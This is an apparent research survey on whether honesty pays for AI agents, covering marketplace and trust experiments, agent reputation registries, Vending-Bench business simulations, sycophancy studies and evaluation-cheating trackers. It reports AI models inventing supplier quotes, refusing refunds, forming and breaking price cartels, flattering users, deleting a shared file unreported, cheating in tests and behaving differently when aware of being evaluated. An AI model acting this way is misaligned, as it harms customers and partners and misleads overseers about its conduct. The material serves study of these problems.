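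Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, but lost 9 percent of them under a strong penalty without a tolerance and 4 percent under each of three more established reputation systems. Dishonest merchants sold less as their star ratings fell, which protected buyers even from merchants that kept lying.

The penalty alone, however, barely changed what merchants wrote. They became more honest only when the software added a note after their reputation fell, saying that their last change to the listing was hurting sales and that they should reverse it. They started lying again if the note disappeared once their reputation recovered. With a version of the note that stayed, the share of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in two others. A note of similar length that didn't mention reputation or sales had almost no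 effect.

The researchers describe the change as self-interest because the note never mentions honesty. But the note does tell the merchant what went wrong and how to fix it, so the result is weak evidence that AI merchants would work this out for themselves. They might not need to if a platform or an owner kept the merchants that sold the most. A penalty could then favor honest merchants by cutting liars' sales below theirs. The experiment did not include this kind of selection.

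Because the rule tolerates some complaints, the researchers calculated that a merchant that kept complaints against it exactly at the limit could harm about 2 percent of buyers without penalty. AI merchants told to try this lied far too much and lost their reputations, but they still misled 24 to 35 percent of buyers. The rule fails when complaints from misled buyers are hardly more frequent than mistaken ones. It might also fail if merchants organized false complaints against their rivals, but the researchers left collusion for future work.

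### Experts whose work the buyer cannot judge

Economists call car repair a credence good because a driver who pays for a new gearbox may never learn whether a cheaper repair would have been enough. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had four AI experts compete for four AI customers, all played by GPT-5.1. Each customer was equally likely to have a serious problem or a minor one, and only the expert could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and fixed only minor problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both kinds. A solved problem was worth 10 to the customer. Customers saw each expert's prices, then chose an expert or stayed out of the market and received 1.6.

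In markets that lasted one round, experts with no stated goal and experts told to maximize their own payoff always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Customers stayed away from both groups. When a liability rule required experts to solve the customer's problem, every customer entered the market, but experts still overcharged when they could. Erlei and Meub didn't test liability over repeated rounds.

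Other markets ran for 16 rounds. In some, customers could recognize experts who had treated them before but couldn't share ratings. In others, customers could see which treatment they had received, so experts couldn't charge for the expensive one after giving the cheap one. The table shows how often experts gave the cheap treatment for a serious problem. The human figures come from a 2011 experiment by Uwe Dulleck and colleagues.

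| What customers could do | People | AI, no stated goal | AI, told to maximize own payoff | AI, told to care only about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 73% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Recognize past experts | 64% | 87% | 100% | 5% |
| See the treatment | 53% | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Both | 36% | 99% | 100% | 2% |

Reputation had little effect on AI experts because their customers hardly used it. AI customers knew they had received the wrong treatment when their problem remained unsolved, but they kept going back to experts who had cheated them if those experts charged low prices. When experts maximized their own payoffs, customers earned a total of $55 if they could recognize individual experts and $160 if they could not. They would have earned $102 by staying out of the market. When experts had no stated goal, being able to recognize them raised customers' earnings from $103 to $184.

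All four experts in a market had the same goal, so honest experts never competed with dishonest ones. When customers could see the treatment, fair experts earned more per round than selfish experts did in separate markets (0.85 versus 0.54 without reputation, and 1.15 versus 0.85 with it). Honesty wasn't always profitable, since experts told to maximize the combined payoff charged so little that they lost money when customers couldn't see the treatment.

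Erlei and Meub also describe an experiment by Erlei (2025) that comes closer to direct competition. Human experts who cared about their customers outcompeted selfish ones by delegating their decisions to a language model whose goal customers could read. This fits the visibility condition, since customers could see the goal before choosing an expert.

### People choosing between bots and humans

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether trustworthy bots win more human partners. Its three experiments had 975 participants. In each round, a person called the selector received 10 points and met two candidates. The selector could ask both candidates one question, and then chose either to keep the points or to invest them with one candidate. The chosen candidate received 30 points and returned as many as it liked. Selectors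 could protect themselves from a selfish candidate only by choosing the other one or not investing.

Some candidates were people and others were GPT-4o bots. Selectors met new pairs of candidates each round and couldn't track individuals, so they could only learn how bots and people behaved in general.

In the first experiment, nobody told selectors which candidates were bots. Bots returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for people, and kept their promises more reliably. Yet selectors chose bots 41 percent of the time and people 45 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The bots' messages were more than twice as long, so selectors could have identified most bots by picking the longer message. Instead, they attributed some of the bots' generosity to people and some of the people's selfishness to bots. They expected bots to return about 5 points fewer than the bots actually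 did.

The second experiment randomly assigned groups to see labels or not. In groups that saw labels, selectors chose bots 36 percent of the time and people 53 percent in the first two rounds, although they didn't expect bots to return less. In the second half of the game, they chose bots 54 percent of the time and people 39 percent. In groups without labels, selectors continued to choose both about equally often.

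The third experiment ran for 18 rounds instead of 10 and again found that labeled bots overtook people. Unlabeled bots also moved ahead, by 50 to 41 percent in the second half, so labels may mainly speed up learning rather than determine who wins. But without labels, selectors also became more likely to keep their points instead of investing them.

This is the most direct test of a trust premium among these studies. Bots competed with less trustworthy people for partners who had real money at stake, and the second experiment varied only whether those partners could tell bots from people. The bots won more partners but did not necessarily earn more. With the first experiment's returns, a chosen bot kept about 11 points and a chosen person about 19, so bots would have had to be chosen about 1.7 times as often as people to earn as much. In the second half of the second experiment, partners chose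 them only about 1.4 times as often. The premium is therefore clearer if fitness means continued use than if it means profit.

The experiments also compared generous bots with people, so they didn't test honest AI systems against deceptive ones. The bots weren't told to maximize their points and couldn't learn from earlier rounds, so they couldn't discover that cheating earned more points. Jiang and colleagues found similar behavior in five other models given the same instructions, but a company could instruct or train its bots differently.

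If all bots carried the same label, a dishonest bot would also benefit from the reputation of the honest ones. If some bots returned nothing and the rest still returned 19.1 points, bots as a group would remain a better investment than people until about 40 percent of the bots were cheats. Selectors would need records of individual bots, or at least of their developers, to avoid the cheats.

### Records that agents cannot discard or fake

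The researchers guaranteed that every label in the laboratory was correct, but in an open market someone else has to establish who an agent is. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes giving each agent a lasting digital identifier and attaching credentials to it, like a tradesperson's licenses. An agent's reputation would consist of credentials from many issuers, which other agents could check automatically and regulators could revoke.

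An agent can escape a bad record if it can get a new identifier. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) therefore proposes admitting an agent only after verifying the person or company that owns it. The agent would also post a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains how verified ownership could help against fake reviews. If an agent registers many identities to praise itself, a reputation system could detect that they all have the same owner and disregard the praise.

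The ERC-8004 registry shows what can happen without such checks. The standard, launched in January 2026, lets anyone register and rate AI agents on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined its records on three blockchains up to mid-May. Owners couldn't rate their own agents, but could get around this rule by opening another account. On each blockchain, at least 98.7 percent of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task.

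The researchers traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer and used this to flag 59 to 91 percent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as part of coordinated groups. A shared source of money suggests coordination but doesn't prove it. On two of the blockchains, most rated agents had no ratings left once the researchers removed those from flagged reviewers.

Faking a reputation was also cheap. One extra rating, costing less than 6 cents, was typically enough to push an agent's average above 90 out of 100. Since the registry didn't limit the size of a rating, a single extreme value could ruin the reputation of an agent with more than 1,500 good ratings. Xiong and colleagues didn't measure whether customers lost money as a result. Many of the registered agents may not have had customers, since only 3 to 15 percent had a valid registration that listed a service.

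To make fake ratings more expensive or less useful, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, propose basing ratings on payments and giving weight to sellers connected to those a buyer already trusts. They tested the method with simulated attackers on records of 66 million agent payments, which averaged about 9 cents. Manipulating the ratings cost attackers about 20 percent of what the targeted buyers spent, so an attacker who could steal more than that would still gain.

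*AgentValve* (2026) limits the loss instead. Each agent sets how much it trusts the agents it knows, and it can pay a stranger only as much as the chain of trust between them allows. If a thousand fake agents are connected to a buyer through one acquaintance, together they can take no more than the amount the buyer trusts that acquaintance with.

Even a genuine record may not keep an agent honest, because an agent with a better reputation attracts more business and so has more to steal. The operators of Evolution, the drug market that vanished with its users' deposits, were in this position. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) find in *Tempting the Agent* that requiring a deposit from the agent can make theft less attractive, but they warn that it also makes honest work more expensive and can affect how much effort an honest agent puts into it.

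## Year-long business simulations: whether the models that lie earn more

The agents in those markets made only a few decisions, such as what to write in a listing. An agent that runs a whole business also has to find suppliers, set prices and keep goods in stock, so lying is only one of many things that affect its earnings. Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses, has each model run a simulated vending machine for a year in *Vending-Bench 2*. The company also reads the models' emails and written reasoning and reports when they lie or cheat. The 2026 results show that a model can set a record without lying, but they don't measure how much other models gained from their lies.

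### Running a vending machine for a year

Each model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. The model searches the internet for wholesalers, orders goods by email, moves them from storage to the machine and sets prices. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

Some suppliers try to exploit the model by quoting unreasonable prices or delivering a different deal from the one they advertised. Honest suppliers also bargain hard, and even a trusted one can go out of business. Unhappy customers may write at any time to demand refunds.

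The instructions tell the model that it will be "judged solely" on its bank balance at the end of the year. Andon Labs has also said that they tell models to do "whatever it takes" to maximize that balance. This wording makes misconduct harder to interpret, because a model might take it as permission to cheat.

In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. A model running a machine alone can lie to suppliers and customers, but in the Arena it can also betray its rivals or join them in a cartel to keep prices high.

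### Liars and honest models from February to June

In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took the lead with an average balance of $8,018. The business magazine Inc. reports $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and says that Opus 4.6 lied to customers about refunds, among other misconduct. According to the fan site Claude World, Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it had also ordered from other suppliers. The supplier cut its price by 40 percent. The model's review of the year listed unpaid refunds among its successes and estimated that they had saved hundreds of dollars.

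Opus 4.6 also organized a price cartel in the Arena. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3, and that the model directed competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later.

In April, Andon Labs tested Opus 4.7 against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Arena. Both received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. Opus 4.7 paid none of them and invented competing quotes when it bargained with suppliers. GPT-5.5 paid them all and quoted real prices, though it did join price cartels. It made more money than Opus 4.7. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs describes GPT-5.5 as "basically clean" and attributes its win to lower prices.

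Customers in the Arena almost always buy the cheapest option, whoever sells it, so GPT-5.5's win there isn't evidence that being trusted earns a seller more. When each model ran a machine alone, Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 in earnings and GPT-5.5 averaged $7,524.

The next Claude model's results seemed to show that honesty lowered earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than earlier models, and that testers found none of those models' other deceptive or power-seeking behavior. Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7 when running alone, and it lost to both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena.

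Most of Opus 4.8's failures had little to do with telling the truth. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership" it could have refused without lying. It often left its machine mostly empty, and it charged much more for Coke than its rivals did and refused to lower the price when sales stopped.

Opus 4.8 earned much more when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High", but still less than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that the long reasoning at "Max" filled the model's working memory, so it had to condense its notes more often and lost more information.

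However, Opus 4.7 also bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.7 invented quotes and Opus 4.8 apparently did not, so lying may explain part of that difference.

In June, Claude Fable 5 behaved badly and earned less than some other models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how it lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so it could dictate the rival's prices. It was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena games, yet it finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 never accepted such a proposal in these games, although it had joined cartels in April. When running alone, Fable 5 earned much less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort.

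### The two results for Opus 5

That summer, Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 running alone. It also played six Arena games, proposed or joined a price cartel in every one, and finished close behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Opus 5 had no rivals in the runs that produced the record $11,182, so it may have gained from inventing quotes but can't have gained from breaking truces. Some press reports merged this result with the one from the competitive runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), for example, describes the $11,182 as the product of a year of competition in which Opus 5 broke agreements with its rivals.

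According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 broke 11 truces in the Arena games, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over the six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. At one point, Opus 5 recognized that fixing prices could break US antitrust law, but it later proposed similar deals, such as dividing up products or agreeing on minimum prices.

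Only some of this is deception as defined earlier. A model that joins a cartel and keeps its word is honest with its rivals, though it makes customers pay more. Breaking a truce is deceptive if the model never meant to keep it. Breaking one could also be profitable, because a model that undercuts the agreed price would take most of the customers until its rivals respond.

### From GPT-6 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2

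By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had raised the record to $15,515, about 39 percent more than Opus 5. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) says that Astra "never lied" and treats it, like GPT-5.5, as a model that scores well without misconduct. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This definition excludes honest mistakes but could miss a deliberate lie that left no trace in the reasoning.

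The same report covers three newer models that all deceived suppliers but didn't collude. GPT-6 Sol earned $14,428 on average. It was the first GPT model the testers had seen lie to suppliers, and it also kept goods it hadn't paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

xAI's Grok 4.7 earned $10,537. It lied to rivals as well as suppliers, refused most refunds and wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. It once asked a wholesaler that charged $2.55 to match a price of $2.45. Two steps later, it told another supplier that the wholesaler was already charging $2.45.

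Claude Opus 5.5 earned $9,235. It considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it each time, but it refused refunds and lied elaborately to suppliers. Once it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. It also claimed to have bought from this distributor for months, when it had done so for about three weeks.

The three models then played four Arena games against one another. GPT-6 Sol won three and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. All three were liars, so these games don't show how an honest model would have done against them.

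In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now led with $16,484, according to the Chinese news report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026). The report doesn't describe how Gemini treated suppliers or customers, so Gemini's score isn't evidence that either lying or honesty earns more.

### Conduct and earnings compared

The table shows average balances from the solo runs, but the descriptions of conduct also draw on the Arena.

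| Model | Average balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No lies found |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, paid few refunds, joined cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Invented quotes, paid no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No known lies to suppliers, paid some refunds |
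| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers and customers, organized a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, paid refunds, joined some cartels |

The six models that lied to suppliers averaged $10,723, and the three with no known lies averaged $10,886. Adding Fable 5 would lower the first average, and adding Opus 4.8 would lower the second.

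These averages can't show whether lying raises earnings, because the models also differ in skill. All three honest models in the table come from OpenAI, and if OpenAI's models are better at business, that advantage could hide a large gain from lying. The scores also reflect rapid general progress. Grok models went from $35 to $10,537 in four versions, and better lying is unlikely to explain all of that increase.

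Each average also comes from only five or six runs. On the leaderboard, Opus 5 averaged $11,182 ± $2,094 and Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 ± $1,181, so the two are practically tied. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is too large to dismiss this way, but its lead over GPT-6 Sol is only $1,087, about the size of the margin on Astra's own score. That smaller lead is weak evidence that the honest model was better.

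Evidence about how models behave is sometimes weak too. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

### What the lies were worth

Refusing refunds seems to have saved the models little. Opus 4.6 estimated that it saved hundreds of dollars over the year. In the Arena, GPT-5.6 Sol paid about $109 a game in refunds, and Opus 5 paid less than $2. These amounts are much smaller than the variation between runs, so they can't explain the ranking.

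Lying to suppliers could be worth much more, because it affects the price of everything a model buys. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. The model then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. On 1,000 sodas, the model would save $350 compared with its old supplier's price.

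But the lie may not account for all of the $350. The new supplier might have offered $1.10 to a buyer who just asked for its best price, in which case the lie added only $100. Similarly, the supplier that gave Opus 4.6 a 40 percent discount might have given an honest customer 30 percent.

Suppose a model buys $10,000 of stock in a year, and invented quotes save it 10 percent more than honest bargaining would. Lying then adds $1,000 to its balance, about nine times what GPT-5.6 Sol paid in refunds in an average Arena game. That advantage could matter between models of similar skill, but it would be hard to detect in five runs.

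The GPT results show that large improvements don't require lying. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and earned 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not been seen lying to them. Astra earned even more than GPT-6 Sol without lying. Some of GPT-6 Sol's improvement may still have come from its lies.

A better experiment would run one model many times, with and without an instruction to be honest, and compare the balances. TechRepublic cites research in which a similar instruction, an explicit ban on coercion, reduced the worst coercive behavior in every model tested. Researchers running the experiment would still have to check that the model obeyed, since the bidders in *Evolving Deception* kept lying after they were told not to.

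### Models that suspect a test

Several of these models suspected or knew that the business wasn't real, which could make them less honest or more honest. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". A model that reasons this way might treat real customers better. Opus 4.8 sometimes reacted the opposite way. It turned down a price-fixing deal because it was "probably against the rules", and the testers concluded that it declined unethical actions because it feared the consequences. By contrast, they quote an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refusing to collude because ethics mattered more than short-term gains.

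If Opus 4.8 is honest mainly because it expects punishment, it may stop being honest where it expects none. Fable 5 raises a similar concern. It lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model was avoiding what is easy to detect rather than what does the most harm. That would make it similar to Hendrycks's agent that tries only not to get caught.

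Fable 5.2's suspicions seem to have reduced its earnings. 新智元 reports that the model remembered the paper about the benchmark, including how the simulation calculates demand. When a supplier went out of business, it suspected a trap, and it took customers' complaints for test questions. It placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly, paying 40 percent more for the same goods. According to Andon Labs, its reluctance to take risks explains only part of the poor result.

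Anthropic has found the same kind of awareness in audits of its own models, which the forum writer cheema (2026) cites in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the newest model's behavior. Without such an estimate, we can't tell whether a simulation overstates or understates how much these models would lie in a real business.

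### A bad name with few consequences

A model that cheats in Vending-Bench seems to risk little. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price among the factors that affect sales, but not how the owner treated earlier customers. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund requests because there was no clear penalty. In the Arena, models could report misconduct to management, but every report got the same automatic reply, that the report "may or may not be acted upon", and nothing followed.

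Customers who don't get a refund apparently keep buying, so cheating them is worthwhile even if the gain is small. Suppliers might refuse to deal with a known liar, but the final-period problem applies to them too, because the models are told that only the balance after one year counts.

The benchmark therefore favors deception more than a market with working reviews or courts would. This makes Astra's record more impressive, because Astra gave up whatever it could have gained by lying and couldn't gain a better reputation in return. It also makes the lying by so many other models weaker evidence of how they would behave where lying has consequences.

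Unlike the sales models, which learned from buyers' choices, these models are not trained on their balances during the test. Buyers could still select for deception unintentionally if they chose models by rank. GPT-6 Sol earned 93 percent as much as Astra, and a simulated year cost $104 in fees with Sol and $810 with Astra. After fees, Astra was ahead by only about $380. A buyer who compared balances and fees would have little reason to prefer Astra, the honest model, and could not tell from those figures that Sol lies.

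### A benchmark with real money

Andon Labs has also started *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), a test with real customers and real losses in which models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. Customers can demand refunds through their bank, leave bad reviews or warn their friends, so a dishonest business could suffer in ways that the vending simulation leaves out.

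The results so far give no evidence on whether honest models earn more. In early December 2026 the scoreboard listed 15 businesses, which had made 12 sales in total. All 15 businesses were losing money, with losses between $18 and $503. The scoreboard records sales and profits, but not how truthfully the models advertised or whether they kept their promises. Even if it did, 12 sales would be far too few to show whether honest businesses keep more of their customers.

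## Deployed systems: what users, buyers and developers reward

The businesses on that scoreboard have almost no customers, but the best-known AI models have hundreds of millions of users. Users, corporate buyers, developers and courts influence which models survive, and they reward different kinds of honesty.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

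OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main measure, which had kept flattery in check.

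Users favored flattery again when a small group tried the new version before its release and seemed to like it. The model also did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company sided with the users and released the update, a decision it soon called wrong. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process.

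OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Pessimists can point out that users' approval helped produce a more deceptive model, and optimists that the developer withdrew it within days, as the dog breeders in Boudry and Friederich's analogy would. But the shift was large enough for people to notice. If OpenAI had reached the same level of flattery through ten small updates, testers might never have objected. The claim that users' approval contributed also rests on OpenAI's own early assessment, in which the company says only that each change may have played a part.

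### Whether people prefer to be flattered

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common flattery is and how people respond to it. They gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

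The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that flattered them or one that did not. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves 25 percent more "in the right" and were 10 percent less willing to make amends than the others.

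Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the live conversations and one of the other experiments, they also trusted the flattering model 6 to 9 percent more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A flatterer can therefore gain the extra trust that people mean to give honest agents, and customers won't punish a model for deception if they think it is being candid.

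These experiments have two weaknesses as evidence about competition. The unflattering model disapproved of what participants had done, so they may have been avoiding criticism rather than seeking praise. They also said what they intended to do, rather than choosing between models.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabeled models. One affirmed the person's views, one challenged them, and one presented several perspectives without taking sides. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the affirming model, compared with the third expected by chance. This group tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging model more often said it gave the most objective advice, so there is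 some demand for candor.

Flattery still appealed to people after longer use. In another of the researchers' studies, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with one of the three models every other day for three weeks or used no AI. Users of the flattering model consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than users of the other two models did, and they felt increasingly understood. But they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral model (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The shopping assistants in *RLHS* lost their good ratings once buyers learned what they had bought, but personal advice seldom has such a clear outcome.

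More flattery doesn't always win more approval, however. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared the default GPT-5.4 mini with three versions instructed to be objective, mildly flattering or very flattering. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9 percent of the time, the default 59.6 percent and the very flattering one 8.7 percent.

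Nearly 400 people then each used one of the four versions to discuss policy or improve emails they had written. They rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the default. But the flattering versions scored no better than the default. The final emails were about equally good with all four. Each version had only about 50 users in each study, so the researchers could have missed a small advantage for the flattering versions. The default agreed with users' stated views 71.7 percent of the time on one test, so it may already flatter people about as much as they like.

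The ratings that developers use in training may also favor flattery less than critics fear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of people's choices between AI answers. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference for validation was often strongest where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

Even a small preference can have a large effect if selection continues long enough. Suppose each flattering agent leaves 52 copies for every 48 that a candid agent leaves. Flattering agents would grow from 1 percent of the population to half in about 57 rounds of selection.

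### Rankings and the willingness to admit ignorance

A model can also mislead people by guessing when it doesn't know the answer. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), the rates were 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

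These rates have no obvious connection with the firm's overall ranking. Carbon took first place in October with a low rate, and Astra took second in November with a very high one. Argon, the most candid of the four, scored nine points below Carbon overall. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a model can rank at or near the top whether or not it guesses often. A buyer who looks only at the ranking therefore doesn't select for candor.

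Some buyers may reasonably prefer the model that guesses. Suppose one model knows the answers to 70 questions in 100 and guesses wrongly on 59 percent of the rest, while another knows 50 and guesses wrongly on 4 percent of the rest. The first gives 70 right answers and about 18 wrong ones, and the second gives 50 right and 2 wrong. The first is more useful as long as the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 1.3 times the benefit of a right one. That condition may hold for someone doing a crossword, but not for a pharmacist checking a dose.

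If a test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50 percent likely to be right. Artificial Analysis's test, AA-Omniscience, penalizes wrong guesses, so developers who compete for a high score have a reason to make their models more candid about what they don't know.

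### What buyers pay for

There is little good evidence that companies switch to AI models they consider honest or pay more for them. A convincing study would compare purchases of models with similar prices and abilities but different records of honesty. Surveys are weaker evidence because they record what people say they want. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted in AI. In their own experiments, however, participants rated the most accurate assistant lowest for satisfaction.

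Companies may behave differently from people chatting with an assistant, since they lose money when an agent does a job badly. Until recently they had few independent records of how agents behave. On December 1, 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

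GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. According to Faisal, the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. These rates have wide margins of error. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, but its true rate could plausibly be between 1.2 and 7.8 percent.

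Suppose these rates carried over to a company's own work, with an agent doing 1,000 jobs a month and each job it cheats on causing $50 of damage. Astra's cheating would cost the company $400 a month and Neon's $4,000, so Astra would be worth up to $3,600 a month more, other things equal. But a company that never discovered the damage would see two agents that both report finishing their jobs, and would buy the cheaper one.

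The tracker is too new to show whether buyers act on it. Buyers who do would have to decide which kind of honesty they need. Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's test but had the highest guessing rate of the four models above. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated more, in 8.0 to 19.5 percent of runs, but the two in the guessing comparison admitted ignorance much more readily. Opus 5.5 seldom cheated but lied elaborately to suppliers in Vending-Bench, so a company that chose a model for its low cheating rate might get one that misleads its business partners.

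Buyers also depend on the tester's independence. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which helps keep them out of training data and makes it harder for developers to train for the test. The company pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Like a financial auditor, it has to avoid favoring its clients for its verdicts to remain useful.

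### How developers select for honesty

Developers can change a model's honesty much more directly than customers can. The news article *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.8 without the part of Opus 4.7's training that covered business skills and resistance to hostile agents. Anthropic had found that this part contributed to dishonesty and other misbehavior.

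In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to overlook flaws in its own work. When it summarized a coding session that contained flaws, it pointed them out 96.3 percent of the time. It also led Artificial Analysis's overall ranking for about a week, so greater honesty didn't prevent it from competing on general ability. But leaving out the training may have had a drawback, since Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench and was much easier for fraudulent suppliers to exploit.

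The improvement is hard to interpret because Opus 4.8 was also better at recognizing tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the model could tell real user data from artificial copies of the same tasks 79 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for Opus 4.7. Early in training, the model had reasoned about how graders would judge its answers. Anthropic says the greater awareness didn't affect the model's behavior.

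AISI looked for cheating more directly in July 2026, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its cybersecurity tests, models had to find a hidden sequence of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. The rules limited what they could attack, and a model cheated if it went outside those limits, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that ran the test. Such cheating is deceptive if it leads the tester to credit the model with a skill it doesn't have.

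All five models tried to cheat in some of their runs. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs each:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

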